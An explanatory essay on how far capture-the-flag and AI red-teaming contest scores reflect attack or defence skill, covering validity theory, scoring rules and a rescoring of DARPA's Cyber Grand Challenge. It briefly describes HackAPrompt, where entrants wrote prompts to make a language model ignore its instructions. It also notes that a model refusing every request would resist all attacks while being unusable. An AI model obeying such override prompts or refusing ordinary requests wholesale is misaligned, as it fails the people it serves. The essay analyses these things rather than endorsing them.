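# What scores in hacking and AI red-teaming contests measure: defensive competence or attacker skill

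## Contest formats and what it means for a score to be valid

In a capture-the-flag (CTF) security contest, people or programs earn points by finding hidden strings of text, called flags, or by giving similar proof that they have broken into a system. Security professionals began holding these contests in the late 1990s to test their own skills, as Lyu, Dotson and colleagues (2026) recount in *CTF for education*, and universities later used them for teaching. Related competitions give points for keeping services running under attack or for repairing faulty software.

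The scores now matter outside the contests. Slides from 2014 on the National Cyber League, a US student competition, list contact with employers and the chance to identify talent among the benefits of competing (*Score! Mapping the National Cyber League Competition Tasks*). *Cybench* (2024) uses 40 puzzles from four contests to measure what language models can do in security. When a team or an AI model tops a scoreboard, what can an employer, a laboratory or a government conclude about its ability to protect a system?

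The answer depends on what earned the points and on what the reader of the score wants to claim.

### What earns points in each format

In a jeopardy contest, players work through a fixed set of puzzles, with no live opponent, and submit a flag for each one they solve. Carnegie Mellon University's picoCTF is a well-known example, and its practice site has more than 270 exercises worth 10 to 500 points each, depending on difficulty. Organisers score a person or a team, and researchers who reuse the puzzles can score an AI model in the same way. The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre's *Effectiveness of CTF education* compares the format to a written exam, because each puzzle yields only a yes or a no. Many of the puzzles call for attack skills, such as exploiting memory errors in a program. The forensics puzzles are the closest to defensive work. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language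 Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) describes them as searches for flags hidden in media files or recorded network traffic.

An attack-defence contest gives each team its own machines to protect while it attacks identical machines held by the others. Iannacone and Bridges (2019), in *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities*, describe one that MIT Lincoln Laboratory ran. A team's defence score combined the share of its flags that opponents failed to capture, the share they left unaltered, and the share of functionality tests that its server passed. Its attack score was the share of flags it took from other teams. The organisers combined the two scores into one total, using a weight they chose. Trickel, Disperati and colleagues, in *Shell We Play A Game?*, recommend the format because players learn both attack and defence, but a reader who sees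 only the total cannot tell how much of it came from each.

In a defence competition, teams only defend, and the organisers supply the attackers (the red team). In the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, each student team (a blue team) defends an identical copy of a small company's network. Volunteers attack the network while software checks at intervals whether its services still work. Teams also receive injects, which are business or administrative tasks such as writing a report for a manager. The organisers score each team as a whole.

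Contests to find and repair vulnerabilities can be played entirely by software. In the final of the Cyber Grand Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA held in 2016, every competitor was a cyber reasoning system, a program that finds, proves and repairs vulnerabilities without human help. DARPA scored each service in each round by multiplying three numbers, which measured whether the service still worked, whether an opponent had broken into it, and how many opponents the system had itself broken into through that service. The score therefore reflected how well the software attacked as well as how well it defended.

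In an AI red-teaming contest, people try to make a model break its rules. In HackAPrompt, a public contest in 2023, entrants wrote prompts to make a language model ignore its instructions and print a set phrase. The attempts in such a contest produce both a leaderboard, which ranks the attackers, and an attack success rate, which describes the target by the share of attempts or goals that succeed. Iannacone and Bridges note that in the older formats, organisers are usually evaluating the participants' skill.

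The resources each format needs affect how common it is. Lyu and colleagues cite earlier work that expected attack-only contests to grow faster than defensive ones because they are smaller, easier to organise, more fun and less stressful to play. A defence competition needs a network for every team and a crew of attackers. Attack scores are therefore easier to find, even for a reader who wants to learn about defence.

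### What defending involves

In practice, defence is a collection of tasks, often divided between people. The table lists eight and marks whether each format lets organisers observe them. A task marked "Yes" may still count for little in the ranking, because its effective weight depends on how widely teams' results on it differ as well as on the points available.

| Defensive task | Jeopardy | Attack-defence | Defence competition | Find and repair | AI red-teaming |
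|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening: closing weaknesses before an attack | No | In part | Yes | In part | Indirectly |
| Monitoring: watching for signs of intrusion | In part | In part | Yes | In part | No |
| Triage: deciding which alerts or faults matter most | No | In part | Yes | In part | No |
| Incident response: containing and removing an intruder | No | In part | Yes | No | No |
| Repair: fixing the flaw that let the intruder in | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
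| Recovery: restoring systems and data | No | In part | Yes | No | No |
| Communication: telling managers, users and authorities what happened | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Keeping services usable throughout | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | If tested |

Traffic-analysis puzzles in jeopardy contests exercise a skill that monitoring needs, but they don't test how players cope with a stream of false alarms. Players know there is something to find, whereas an analyst on shift doesn't, and most traffic on a real network is harmless. False alarms take up the analyst's working hours. Iannacone and Bridges quote the evaluators of intrusion detectors in a 1998 DARPA test, who warned that hundreds of false alarms a day make a system almost unusable even if it catches most attacks.

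The systems in the Cyber Grand Challenge could patch programs and write network rules to block attacks, which is why hardening and monitoring get partial marks. The systems had no customers to inform or backups to restore.

An AI red-teaming contest can show how well a developer hardened a model beforehand, but the entrants who earn the points do none of the hardening. Resistance to attack also doesn't show that the model is still useful. A model that refused every request would resist every attack, so organisers learn whether a model is usable only if they also test it with ordinary requests.

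The defence competition covers the whole list, but compresses it into a few days on an invented company's network. This leaves out most of the routine work of a security job, and students take over a system they did not build.

A defender also has to consider every way into a system, while an attacker needs only one. Lyu and colleagues describe this as a contrast between efficiency in attack and completeness in protection, and they regard the two mindsets as complementary. They also hold that attacking teaches people how to defend. People may well learn defense this way, but that does not establish that the best attacker in a group is also its best defender.

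### What it means for a score to be valid

Psychologists faced the same problem with tests of intelligence and personality, and their vocabulary fits contests well. It starts from the idea that a test can be called valid only for a stated purpose. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) wrote in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, likewise treated validity as a property of what scores mean, and applied the principle to work samples and realistic simulations as well as written tests. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), which three American professional associations publish jointly, defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use.

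Each new use of a score needs its own evidence. According to the chapter *Validity* in the *Standards*, for example, evidence that a mathematics test places students in suitable courses does not justify using the test to evaluate their teachers. Similarly, a CTF score might be a sound basis for hiring someone to write exploits but a poor one for choosing who runs a monitoring centre at night.

Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, turned this into a working method. Anyone who wants to use a score writes out each inference between the performance and the conclusion, along with its assumptions, and then checks whether the chain is complete and plausible. More ambitious conclusions need more support. For a contest, the chain might run from "this team captured the most flags" to "this team is good at attacking" to "this team is good at security" to "this team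 would protect a hospital", and each step needs its own evidence.

Several kinds of evidence can be used in the argument. People still commonly use the older names for them, although the *Standards* now treat them all as evidence for a single concept of validity.

**Content validity** is how well a test covers what it is meant to measure. Cronbach and Meehl described establishing it as showing that the test's items are a sample of the universe that interests the investigator. A contest made up of cryptography and reverse-engineering puzzles has poor content validity as a test of incident response, because none of the puzzles involves containing an intruder. Checking for it is fairly mechanical and means comparing the job's tasks with the contest's. The National Cyber League slides describe a plan to make this comparison using a model of a security tester's job, partly to learn which skills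 the competition involved. Even a perfect match would have shown only that the contest covered security testing, which is largely attack work.

**Construct validity** concerns whether a score reflects a given construct, a quality such as anxiety or defensive competence that people can't observe directly and must infer from a pattern of results. Cronbach and Meehl imagined a test that correlates .50 (on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation) with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation describes a relation to sweating, and it becomes evidence about anxiety only after other studies have ruled out rival explanations, such as the test measuring academic ambition. If a contest score reflects defensive competence, experienced system administrators should on average outscore exploit writers with no defensive experience, and the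 opposite result would count against that interpretation.

Messick named two ways this can go wrong. A test may omit important parts of the construct (construct underrepresentation) or measure things outside it (construct-irrelevant variance). Each "No" in the table is a case of underrepresentation if someone reads that format's score as a measure of defence. One of Messick's examples of irrelevant variance was a reading test whose passage some pupils already know. CTFs have a similar problem because players publish their solutions and the website CTFtime collects them. An AI model trained on a puzzle's solution may produce the flag without the skill the puzzle was meant to test.

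It is harder to settle whether attack skill is itself irrelevant variance in a test of defence, and much of the disagreement about contest scores comes from this question. The NCSC considers adversarial thinking essential for dealing with incidents. On that view, captured flags are direct evidence about one part of defence. Someone who takes defence to mean steady administration, good monitoring and quick recovery will see the same flags as distorting the score. Cronbach and Meehl describe a similar problem in testing aggressiveness. If one person counts only overt assault as aggressiveness and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that satisfies one of them can persuade the other that the test fails. Anyone who claims that a contest measures defence therefore has to say what defence includes.

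**Predictive validity** is the extent to which scores correlate with a later, independently measured outcome, called the criterion. To test a contest's predictive validity, an employer could record applicants' scores, hire without looking at them, and a year later compare the scores with how quickly each person contained intrusions in unannounced drills. Good criteria are hard to find in security. For example, a year without breaches may mean that the defence was good or that nobody attacked.

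Contest scores are unlikely to correlate very highly with job performance. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) puts the average correlation with job performance at .42 for structured interviews, among the best predictors reviewed, and at .33 for work sample tests, in which applicants carry out part of the job. A correlation of .33 accounts for about 11% of the variation in performance. A contest is at best a loose work sample, so a correlation of .33 would be respectable.

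**Range restriction** can make a useful score look useless. It arises when the people in a study differ less from one another than the people about whom the investigator wants to draw conclusions. Finalists who have all come through a hard qualifying round have similar scores, so among them the scores will predict job performance less well than among everyone who entered. Suppose the correlation among all entrants is *r*, and the finalists' scores have a standard deviation *u* times as large as that of the whole field. If the organisers selected on the score itself and the relation is linear with even scatter, the correlation among finalists is

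*ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²).

With *r* = .50 and *u* = .50, this comes to about .28. A weak correlation among elite players is thus poor evidence that contest scores mean little. But not every weak correlation should be corrected upward. Sackett and colleagues found that researchers had for decades overstated the value of many hiring tests by applying large corrections to studies of existing employees, where the restriction was usually small. They advise against making a correction without a sound basis for estimating the amount of restriction.

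A score is **reliable** if repeating the measurement would give much the same result. If an AI agent solves 12 of 40 puzzles on one run and 25 on the next, neither run by itself is a good guide to its ability. Yet according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Judges can also be inconsistent, which matters particularly in AI red-teaming, where someone has to decide whether a model's answer broke a rule. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) counts agreement between raters as a necessary condition for a valid benchmark score.

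A reliable score is not necessarily valid. Software that checks every minute whether a web page loads will measure availability consistently, but it won't detect whether the team told customers about stolen data.

### Three claims about a contest score

People who cite a contest result generally rely on one of three claims, and they can easily switch between them without noticing.

1. The score reflects attack skill: those who rank higher are better at finding and exploiting weaknesses.
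2. The score reflects defensive skill: those who rank higher are better at the tasks in the table, or at some stated part of them.
3. The score predicts performance outside the contest, whether in a job, on a real network or, for an AI model's safeguards, against attackers who never entered.

Jeopardy scores are the most direct evidence of attacker skill, since a flag usually proves a successful attack on a puzzle. But rankings may also reflect team size, free time or access to old solutions. Claiming that a score measures defensive competence requires evidence that defensive work was observed in the contest and that this work, rather than attack, separated the high scores from the low ones.

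CTF scores might predict success in a defensive job even if the puzzles involve no defence. Cronbach and Meehl made a similar point when they remarked that an employer may not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks and still use a block test that predicts something else. CTF scores might be predictive because people who spend their weekends on puzzles are persistent and learn quickly. An employer could use that correlation when hiring people, but it would be risky to assume that it holds for an AI model, whose puzzle scores need not go together with persistence or quick learning.

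## What scoring rules reward, and when attack and defence can be separated

A contest's rulebook states how many points are available for attack and for defence, but only the results show how much each affected the ranking.

### Effective weight

Suppose a team's total is *S* = *A* + *D*, where *A* is its attack points and *D* its defence points. The effective weight of attack is

cov(*A*, *S*) / var(*S*).

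Here var(*S*) is the variance of the totals, which measures how widely teams differ, and cov(*A*, *S*) is the covariance of attack points with totals, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. The effective weight of defence is cov(*D*, *S*) / var(*S*), and the two weights always add up to 1. If every team earns the same *D*, the effective weight of defence is zero, however many points it carries. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) traces the measure to Stanley and Wang's 1968 work on test scores.

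The table gives results from two invented contests with the same five teams.

| Team | Contest 1: attack (max 300) | Contest 1: defence (max 700) | Contest 1: total | Contest 2: attack (max 700) | Contest 2: defence (max 300) | Contest 2: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 650 | 900 | 405 | 50 | 455 |
| 2 | 200 | 640 | 840 | 395 | 100 | 495 |
| 3 | 150 | 645 | 795 | 400 | 150 | 550 |
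| 4 | 100 | 640 | 740 | 395 | 200 | 595 |
| 5 | 50 | 650 | 700 | 405 | 250 | 655 |

In Contest 1, defence carries 70% of the points, but the five teams' defence scores are all within ten points of one another. Attack therefore has an effective weight of 99.6%, and the ranking follows attack scores exactly. In Contest 2, attack carries 70% of the points, but the teams' attack scores are nearly level, perhaps because they all found the same easy exploit. Defence therefore has an effective weight of 99.6% and decides the order. So even when attack carries most of the points, it doesn't necessarily determine the ranking.

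Real contests are less extreme. DEF CON, an annual hacker conference in Las Vegas, hosts an attack-defence contest. Order of the Overflow's *A New Order for a New Era* explains that the organisers set the 2018 weights at 40% for attack, 40% for defence and 20% for "king of the hill" tasks, in which teams compete for the best solution to a problem. They scaled each part so that its top team received full marks, which equalised the maximum scores but not the spreads. In the results for all 24 teams, published in Order of the Overflow's *DEF CON CTF 2018* (2018), the standard deviation is 94 for attack points and 66 for defence points. The effective weights were 45.7% for attack, 28.8% for defence and 25.5% for king of the hill.

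Defence scores were closer together partly because even weak attackers could earn defence points. In each round when successful exploits were in use, a team gained a defence point for each of its services that nobody exploited. The team pasten had 2 attack points, the fewest of all, but ranked 11th on defence with 258 points and finished 23rd overall.

The weighting also affected who won. PPP beat DEFKOR00T on defence and on king of the hill, but DEFKOR00T won by 940 points to 914 because of its lead in attack. If attack had counted for 30% and defence for 50%, PPP would have won by about one point with the same play.

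Effective weights describe one field of entrants, so the same rules can produce different weights the next year. They can also be negative, which is why Paruolo and colleagues warn against reading them as shares of the variance. If attack and defence scores are correlated, they overlap, and dividing the overlap between them requires a further convention. Carlson (2014) showed in *What Differential Weighting of Subsets of Items Does and Does Not Accomplish* that a component's unique contribution is unambiguous only when the components are uncorrelated. At DEF CON in 2018, attack and defence points correlated at .74.

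The choice of weights matters little when the parts of a score are highly correlated. Childs, Elgie and colleagues (2004), in *IRT-Linked Standard Errors of Weighted Composites*, tried three sets of weights for the question types in an Ontario mathematics test. Every reweighted total correlated at .97 or higher with the plain sum, since pupils who did well on one type generally did well on the others. The weights given to attack and defence therefore matter most in contests where the good attackers and the good defenders are different teams.

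A component can also contribute a larger share of the noise than of the points. *Nominal Weights in Multivariate Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2016) uses an illustrative exam in which written questions carry 40% of the score range. They account for 42% of the variance in examinees' underlying scores but 68% of the error variance, the part that depends on which questions happened to come up. Attack points could also add disproportionate noise in a contest with few services, where one lucky discovery may earn many points.

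### Adding, multiplying and redistributing points

Effective weight describes a finished contest. During play, the scoring rule also affects what teams choose to do.

Consider a team with one flawed service over ten rounds. If the team does nothing, the service stays up and a rival breaks in every round. If the team repairs the flaw, the service is down for two rounds and safe for the other eight. If the team takes the service offline, nobody can break in, but nobody can use it either. The table shows what each choice is worth under three rules:

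- **Additive:** the team gets a point for each round the service is up and another for each round without a break-in, on top of any attack points.
- **Multiplicative:** the team's score is its attack points times the share of rounds in which the service is up.
- **Zero-sum:** points only move between teams. The team loses 19 for each round with a break-in and 19 for each round offline.

| Choice | Additive | Multiplicative, 100 attack points | Multiplicative, 10 attack points | Zero-sum |
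|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 100 | 10 | −190 |
| Repair | 18 | 80 | 8 | −38 |
| Take offline | 10 | 0 | 0 | −190 |

The additive rule gives any team eight points for the repair, however well the team attacks. A reader with the separate components can work out each team's defence score.

The multiplicative rule simplifies the one used at DEF CON in 2008. According to *DefCon CTF 2008 Overview* (2008), the organisers multiplied attack points by the percentage of service checks passed, so that teams couldn't make themselves immune by switching their servers off. The rule worked against that tactic, as the zeros in the table show. But the formula doesn't count the break-ins a team suffers, so repairing the flaw lowers the team's own score and helps only by denying points to a rival. If each break-in gives the rival one point, the strong attacker gives up 20 points to deny 10, while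 the weak attacker gives up only 2, so the repair improves only the weak attacker's position relative to the rival. The rules of the contest CBS CTF go further, awarding no defence points but still multiplying service points by uptime. The Cyber Grand Challenge also multiplied by a factor for security, which rewarded repair directly.

Taking logarithms turns a product into a sum and leaves the ranking unchanged. An analyst can then calculate effective weights for a multiplicative contest, provided no team scored zero.

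The 2013 DEF CON finals were zero-sum, with twenty teams competing for a fixed total of 50,000 points, called flags. Under LegitBS's *Finals 2013 Rules* (2013), teams that broke into a service split 19 of the victim's flags. If a service failed an availability check, its team also lost 19 flags, but these were divided equally among all other teams whose copies were up. When a team's closest rival was the only attacker, a break-in widened the gap between them by 38 flags. With every other team up, going offline for a round widened it by only 20. A team concerned with one rival therefore had a reason to switch off a service rather than risk a break-in, even though its users might have needed it.

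Doing nothing can be the best choice if attackers may not find the flaw. Let *p* be the chance of a break-in in each round while the flaw is open. Under the additive rule, doing nothing earns 20 − 10*p* points on average, against 18 for repair. Under the zero-sum rule, it loses 190*p* points on average, against 38 for repair. Under both rules, repair is the better choice only if *p* is above 0.2. A team that leaves a known flaw open and suffers no break-in outscores one that fixed it. Iannacone and Bridges warn more generally that the method of reducing security to a single number can encourage bad security.

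The 2013 final showed that a zero-sum rule can punish teams that neglect defence. Good attackers who hadn't focused on defending lost many flags and generally couldn't win them back fast enough, according to LegitBS's *final writeup* (2013). Scores could also change for reasons that had little to do with skill in attack or defence. Fourteen teams noticed that they could submit their own stolen tokens, the strings that proved a break-in, to reduce the thieves' shares. For teams with fewer than fifty flags, the final score could depend on the order in which the software processed gains and losses.

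Later DEF CON organisers moved away from zero-sum scoring. In *DEF CON CTF 2020 was held Friday, August 7th through Sunday 9th* (2020), Order of the Overflow accepts that the rule stops a team from building a decisive lead through a single service, but objects that slower teams soon run out of points, after which stealing from them earns nothing. An easy theft early on can then earn more than a hard one later. The organisers instead retired any service once one team had taken 600 flags from it. This kept the value of a flag constant, but it ended some services before players had reached their deeper flaws.

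### Why one break-in mixes two abilities

Even a perfect record of attacks doesn't immediately separate attack skill from defence skill. A break-in may mean that the attacker was good or that the defender was poor. A simple model makes the problem exact. Give each attacker *i* an ability *a*ᵢ and each defender *j* an ability *d*ⱼ, and let

P(attacker *i* breaks defender *j*) = logistic(*a*ᵢ − *d*ⱼ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a*ᵢ − *d*ⱼ)).

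If the attacker and defender have equal ability, the attacker has a 50% chance of breaking in. That chance rises to 73% if the attacker is one unit better than the defender and falls to 27% if the attacker is one unit worse.

Adding the same constant *c* to every *a* and every *d* leaves every probability unchanged, because (*a*ᵢ + *c*) − (*d*ⱼ + *c*) = *a*ᵢ − *d*ⱼ. An attacker at 1 facing a defender at 0 has the same chance of success as an attacker at 4 facing a defender at 3. We therefore can't distinguish a field of experts from a field of beginners whose abilities differ by the same amounts, however much data we have from the contest. Contest results have no natural zero, so they can show that a team is a strong defender only relative to somebody else.

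Results are even harder to interpret when a single defender faces a single pool of attackers. They can rank the attackers against each other, but they show the defender's ability only relative to that pool. Suppose a hospital's security team has ability 0 and faces a student pool with ability −2.2, while a bank's team has ability 2 and faces a professional pool with ability 1.6. Attackers break into the hospital 10% of the time and the bank 40% of the time, even though the bank has the better defenders.

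A match between two teams also cannot separate attack from defence. It yields two rates, one for each direction of attack, which estimate *a*₁ − *d*₂ and *a*₂ − *d*₁. Each team has both an attack and a defence ability, which makes four unknowns. Fixing the zero point reduces these to three, but the match provides only two estimates.

**Crossing attackers with defenders** solves much of this. If one attacker faces two defenders, the attacker's ability cancels out of the comparison between them. In this model, *a*ᵢ − *d*ⱼ equals the log-odds of success, which is the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. An attacker who breaks one defender 73% of the time and a second 50% of the time has log-odds of 1 and 0, so the second defender is stronger by one unit. A different attacker who breaks the weaker defender 50% of the time should then break the stronger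 one 27% of the time. If the real figure is 60%, the crossed design has revealed that the model is wrong for these players.

With *n* attackers and *m* defenders, there are *nm* rates to observe and only *n* + *m* − 1 free abilities to estimate. A contest in which 16 teams all attack one another has 240 directed pairings and 31 free abilities. The organisers of the 16-team 2019 DEF CON contest published every recorded exploitation event and invited recalculations (Order of the Overflow, *DEF CON CTF 2019*, 2019). An analyst would still need to know who tried and failed, because a missing break-in can also mean that nobody tried. In 2020 the organisers gave many services a separate copy for each pairing, 256 in all. This kept one team's attack from knocking a service offline for everyone else, and it would also make the pairings cleaner to analyse.

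**Common reference opponents** make scores comparable between contests that share no players. If organisers run the same frozen set of attacks against every defender, they can define that set's ability as zero and compare defenders across events and years. They can compare attackers in the same way by having every group try to break the same reference server. However, *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (2025) points out that an attacker's choices depend on where the defender has put protection, and replaying old attacks holds those choices fixed. A defender could therefore score well by blocking only the reference attacks.

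The model itself leaves out much of what happens in a contest:

- **Learning.** In 2013, teams received recordings of their own network traffic after a ten-minute delay. A victim could study an exploit, repair the flaw and use the exploit on others, so being attacked raised both its abilities.
- **Specialised skills.** One number can't describe an attacker who is excellent on web applications and hopeless on compiled programs. The ranking then depends on which services the organisers wrote.
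- **Shared exploits.** Teams run identical services, and an exploit that works on one unpatched copy generally works on all of them. Fifteen break-ins with one exploit are much weaker evidence than fifteen independent successes.
- **Strategy.** A team may have a working exploit and choose not to use it.

Analysts can account for specialised skills by estimating abilities for each type of service, and for shared exploits by counting the first success separately. Strategy is harder to account for because the data don't include attacks that a team held back.

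### When to attack, patch or hold back

Researchers have studied these choices with game theory, mostly with national governments in mind. *Would a ‘Cyber Warrior’ Protect Us?* modelled organisations that both attack and defend, and concluded that whoever first discovers a flaw should attack. In that model, each side makes one choice and the game ends.

*How Shall We Play a Game?* (Bao, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2017) models a game of many rounds in which neither player can see what the other has discovered. A player who knows of a flaw can attack, release a patch, stockpile the flaw for later or, once a patch is out, do nothing. Attacking and patching both give information away, because an opponent may detect an attack and send the same exploit back, called ricocheting, or may study a patch to work out the flaw it fixes. Each player has separate values for skill at discovering flaws,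 ricocheting attacks, patching machines and building exploits from patches, and for the gain from a successful attack. The researchers then calculated a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone.

The best plan varied with these values. In one case, one player could patch faster but had much more to lose from attacks than the opponent, who ricocheted 90% of them. That player did best by releasing a patch and attacking two rounds later, while the opponent was still patching. In another case, neither player should ever attack. When Bao and colleagues removed ricocheting from that case, both players attacked until the end. When they slowed one player's patching instead, the other attacked.

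Players also tended to be more aggressive in shorter games, where retaliation had less time to hurt them. Most contests last a weekend and end at an announced time, so participants may attack more than they would in a conflict with no fixed end.

*Expected Exploitability* (2021) applied the model to the flaw behind EternalBlue, a well-known Windows exploit. If the opponent probably had no working exploit, the player held back, because an attack might teach the opponent how to build one. DEF CON's organisers saw similar caution in 2020, when they let teams hide an attack from its victim for half the points. Teams hid almost all their attacks in the first half of the contest. Later, their choices seemed to depend on the victim's rank, how soon the service would be retired and whether the victim was likely to notice.

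A rerun of the Cyber Grand Challenge showed that better timing can raise a system's score even when its software is no better at finding, exploiting or repairing flaws. Bao and colleagues took the third-placed system, Shellphish, estimated its technical abilities from the first 15 of 95 rounds, and used their model to decide when it should attack and patch from then on. Its total rose from 254,452 to 268,543 points, which would have been enough for second place and a further $250,000 in prize money.

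In a separate rerun of the last rounds, the team using the improved strategy withdrew some patches after learning how much they reduced availability, and it scored more partly because it left that software unrepaired. Both reruns held the other teams' actions fixed, and real opponents might have responded, so the exact gain is uncertain. The result still shows that a modest difference in rank can come from strategy alone.

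A capable team may thus get a low attack score because it was protecting its exploits, or a low patching score because it judged that patching would cause too much downtime. Whether this strategic skill is worth measuring depends on how the score will be used. It would be relevant to a government deciding whether to disclose a flaw. A hospital's security staff can't use an exploit against a criminal group that attacks them, so for them much of this skill is what Messick called construct-irrelevant variance.

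Bao and colleagues list deception and limited staff among the things they don't cover, and they treat each flaw as a separate game. *Adversarial Knapsack and Secondary Effects of Common Information for Cyber Operations* (2024) adds limits on resources and assumes that developing an exploit or patch takes ten to a hundred times the resources of applying a patch. Under that assumption, a contest that makes every team write its own patches tests a task that is less common and takes more resources than installing other people's patches.

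### The argument for giving attack more points

Organisers have practical reasons to favour attack. An attack is easy to verify because a stolen token proves that someone broke in, while a service's survival is little evidence of its defender's skill. Patches are also hard to test. DEF CON's organisers have run functional tests on patches before deploying them since 2018, but in 2020 they still had to check patches by hand and threaten to disqualify any team whose patch passed the tests and then broke its service.

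A score that is easy to verify is more reliable, but it doesn't necessarily measure defence. Childs and colleagues cite an exam whose multiple-choice section was more reliable than its written section but correlated less well with the outcome of interest. Contests can also collect evidence of defence if organisers accept some subjective judging. Under ISEAGE's *Competition Scoring Guide*, written for a defence competition, a team loses 100 points for each flag that attackers capture or plant. The team can earn back up to 50 by explaining how the attackers got in and how it will prevent a repeat. The red team judges these explanations subjectively, which makes the score somewhat less reliable, but they test incident response, which counting captured flags can't do.

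People who favour offence-weighted scoring can also argue, like Lyu and colleagues, that attacking teaches people how to defend. But any resulting improvement should appear in the defence score, so there is no need to award more points for knowing about attacks.

The .74 correlation between attack and defence at DEF CON in 2018 may not justify using attack to measure defence outside the contest. All the teams ran the same services, so finding one flaw helped a team both to exploit its rivals and to patch its own copy. Large, well-practised teams probably did better at everything, too. Neither link necessarily exists in a job where a vendor writes the patches and the defender's main task is to notice an intruder. The attackers who lost heavily in 2013 show that skill in attack doesn't always come with skill in defence, even in a contest.

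Attack-heavy scoring is reasonable when the aim is to find good attackers. *DefCon CTF 2008 Overview* describes that contest as a measure of hacking skill. For other uses, organisers can publish attack and defence points separately, as they did in 2018. An employer looking for defenders can then rank teams by their defence points.

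## Rescoring two contests between automated security systems

Anyone with a contest's archived data can change a rule, or one team's decisions, and recalculate the result. Two DARPA contests between cyber reasoning systems left enough data to do this. In the 2016 final of the Cyber Grand Challenge, the systems attacked one another while defending their own services. In the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in 2025, systems found and repaired flaws in copies of real software, and a repair earned more points than a discovery.

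### The Cyber Grand Challenge formula

Seven systems played the 2016 final, over 95 rounds of at least five minutes each. All seven started with identical copies of each service. In every round a system could submit exploits for its rivals' copies, patches for its own copy, and network rules to filter incoming traffic. Team Shellphish (2017), in *Cyber Grand Shellphish*, gave the score for one service in one round as

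availability × security × evaluation.

- **Availability** ran from 0 to 100. It was the lower of two marks, one for whether the program still worked and one for how much a patch had slowed or enlarged it.
- **Security** was 2 if no rival broke into the service that round and 1 if at least one did.
- **Evaluation** ran from 1 to 2. It was 1 plus the share of the six rivals whose copies the system broke into, so an exploit that worked on two of them gave 1.33.

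The table works through one service in one round.

| What happens | Availability | Security | Evaluation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system does nothing and nobody breaks in | 100 | 2 | 1 | 200 |
| The system does nothing and a rival breaks in | 100 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Its patched copy holds and its exploit works on two rivals | 95 | 2 | 1.33 | 253 |
| A rival gets past the patch and its exploit works on two rivals | 95 | 1 | 1.33 | 127 |
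| It has just submitted a patch | 0 | Any | Any | 0 |
| Its copy holds at full speed and its exploit works on all six | 100 | 2 | 2 | 400 |

The fifth row mattered most. Every patch took its service down for a round, and a system without an exploit lost 200 points as a result. It lost 100 points for each round in which it was broken into, so a patch had to prevent two rounds of break-ins to make up for the downtime, and more than two if it slowed the program.

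Because the rule multiplied attack and defence scores, a system's attack skill also affected how many points it earned for defence. Keeping rivals out of a service for one round earned 100 points for a system with no exploit and 200 for one whose exploit worked on every rival.

### Why Shellphish came third

Team Shellphish compiled the results below from the archived data. A service-round is one service in one round.

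| Team | Final points | Flags captured | Services it exploited | Service-rounds with flags lost | Services with flags lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForAllSecure | 270,042 | 187 | 11 | 160 | 16 |
| TECHx | 262,036 | 214 | 4 | 61 | 14 |
| Shellphish | 254,452 | 402 | 15 | 68 | 12 |
| DeepRed | 251,759 | 265 | 6 | 87 | 15 |
| CodeJitsu | 247,534 | 392 | 9 | 104 | 16 |
| CSDS | 246,437 | 22 | 2 | 189 | 18 |
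| Disekt | 236,248 | 210 | 6 | 127 | 17 |

Shellphish came third even though it captured the most flags, exploited the most services and lost flags on the fewest. Its system patched every service it could, usually as soon as the rules allowed. The team chose this strategy because it expected rivals to exploit about 70% of services, but CSDS, the hardest hit, lost flags on only 18 of 82. Patching therefore took dozens of Shellphish's services offline for a round when nobody exploited them. Team Shellphish estimated that this downtime lost it about 17,000 points, more than the 15,590 by which it trailed the winner.

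Shellphish patched 78 services but had to withdraw the patch from ten because it broke the program and from seven because it made the program run too slowly. A software bug also made the system submit several versions of some patches, and each version caused more downtime.

TECHx had the best record in the final, losing flags to break-ins in 61 service-rounds, and CSDS had the worst, losing them in 189. At 100 points per service-round, that difference was worth about 12,800 points, less than Shellphish lost by switching services off to patch them.

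A rank correlation gives a rough idea of what the final order reflected. It is 1 when two orders match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. With *n* teams and no ties, it equals

1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a team's two ranks. Final places correlated at only 0.14 with flags captured and at 0.39 with how rarely a team lost flags. Attack and defence correlated much better with each other, at 0.75. The winner accounts for much of the mismatch. Leave out ForAllSecure, and the correlation between final place and defence rises to 0.94, while the one between final place and attack rises to 0.54. One team can thus change the answer completely.

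ForAllSecure's system, Mayhem, captured its last flag in round 49 and stopped playing because of a fault. From then on, its score in each round stayed within 100 points of what a system doing nothing would have earned. Mayhem had built up its lead in the first half and had lost little to downtime because it had patched only ten programs.

Measurement error affected the order too. In a service's first round, no team could yet have patched it, so every team should have received the same availability mark. The teams' average marks for these first rounds ranged from 0.9824 for Shellphish to 0.9985 for CSDS. If those two teams had swapped measurement errors, the gap between their scores would have changed by about 3.2%, more than the gap between second and third place. In round 39, Shellphish patched one service, and the measured performance of all its other patched services collapsed. The system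 responded by withdrawing all its patches. Over rounds 40 to 42, it scored about 4,900 points less than a system that did nothing would have.

### What a system that did nothing would have scored

Team Shellphish used the archive to ask how it would have done with other strategies.

| Strategy | Points | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Patch almost everything once (what happened) | 254,452 | 3rd |
| Attack but never patch | 267,065 | 2nd |
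| Patch each service only after attacking it | 271,506 | 1st |
| Connect, then do nothing | 255,678 | 3rd |

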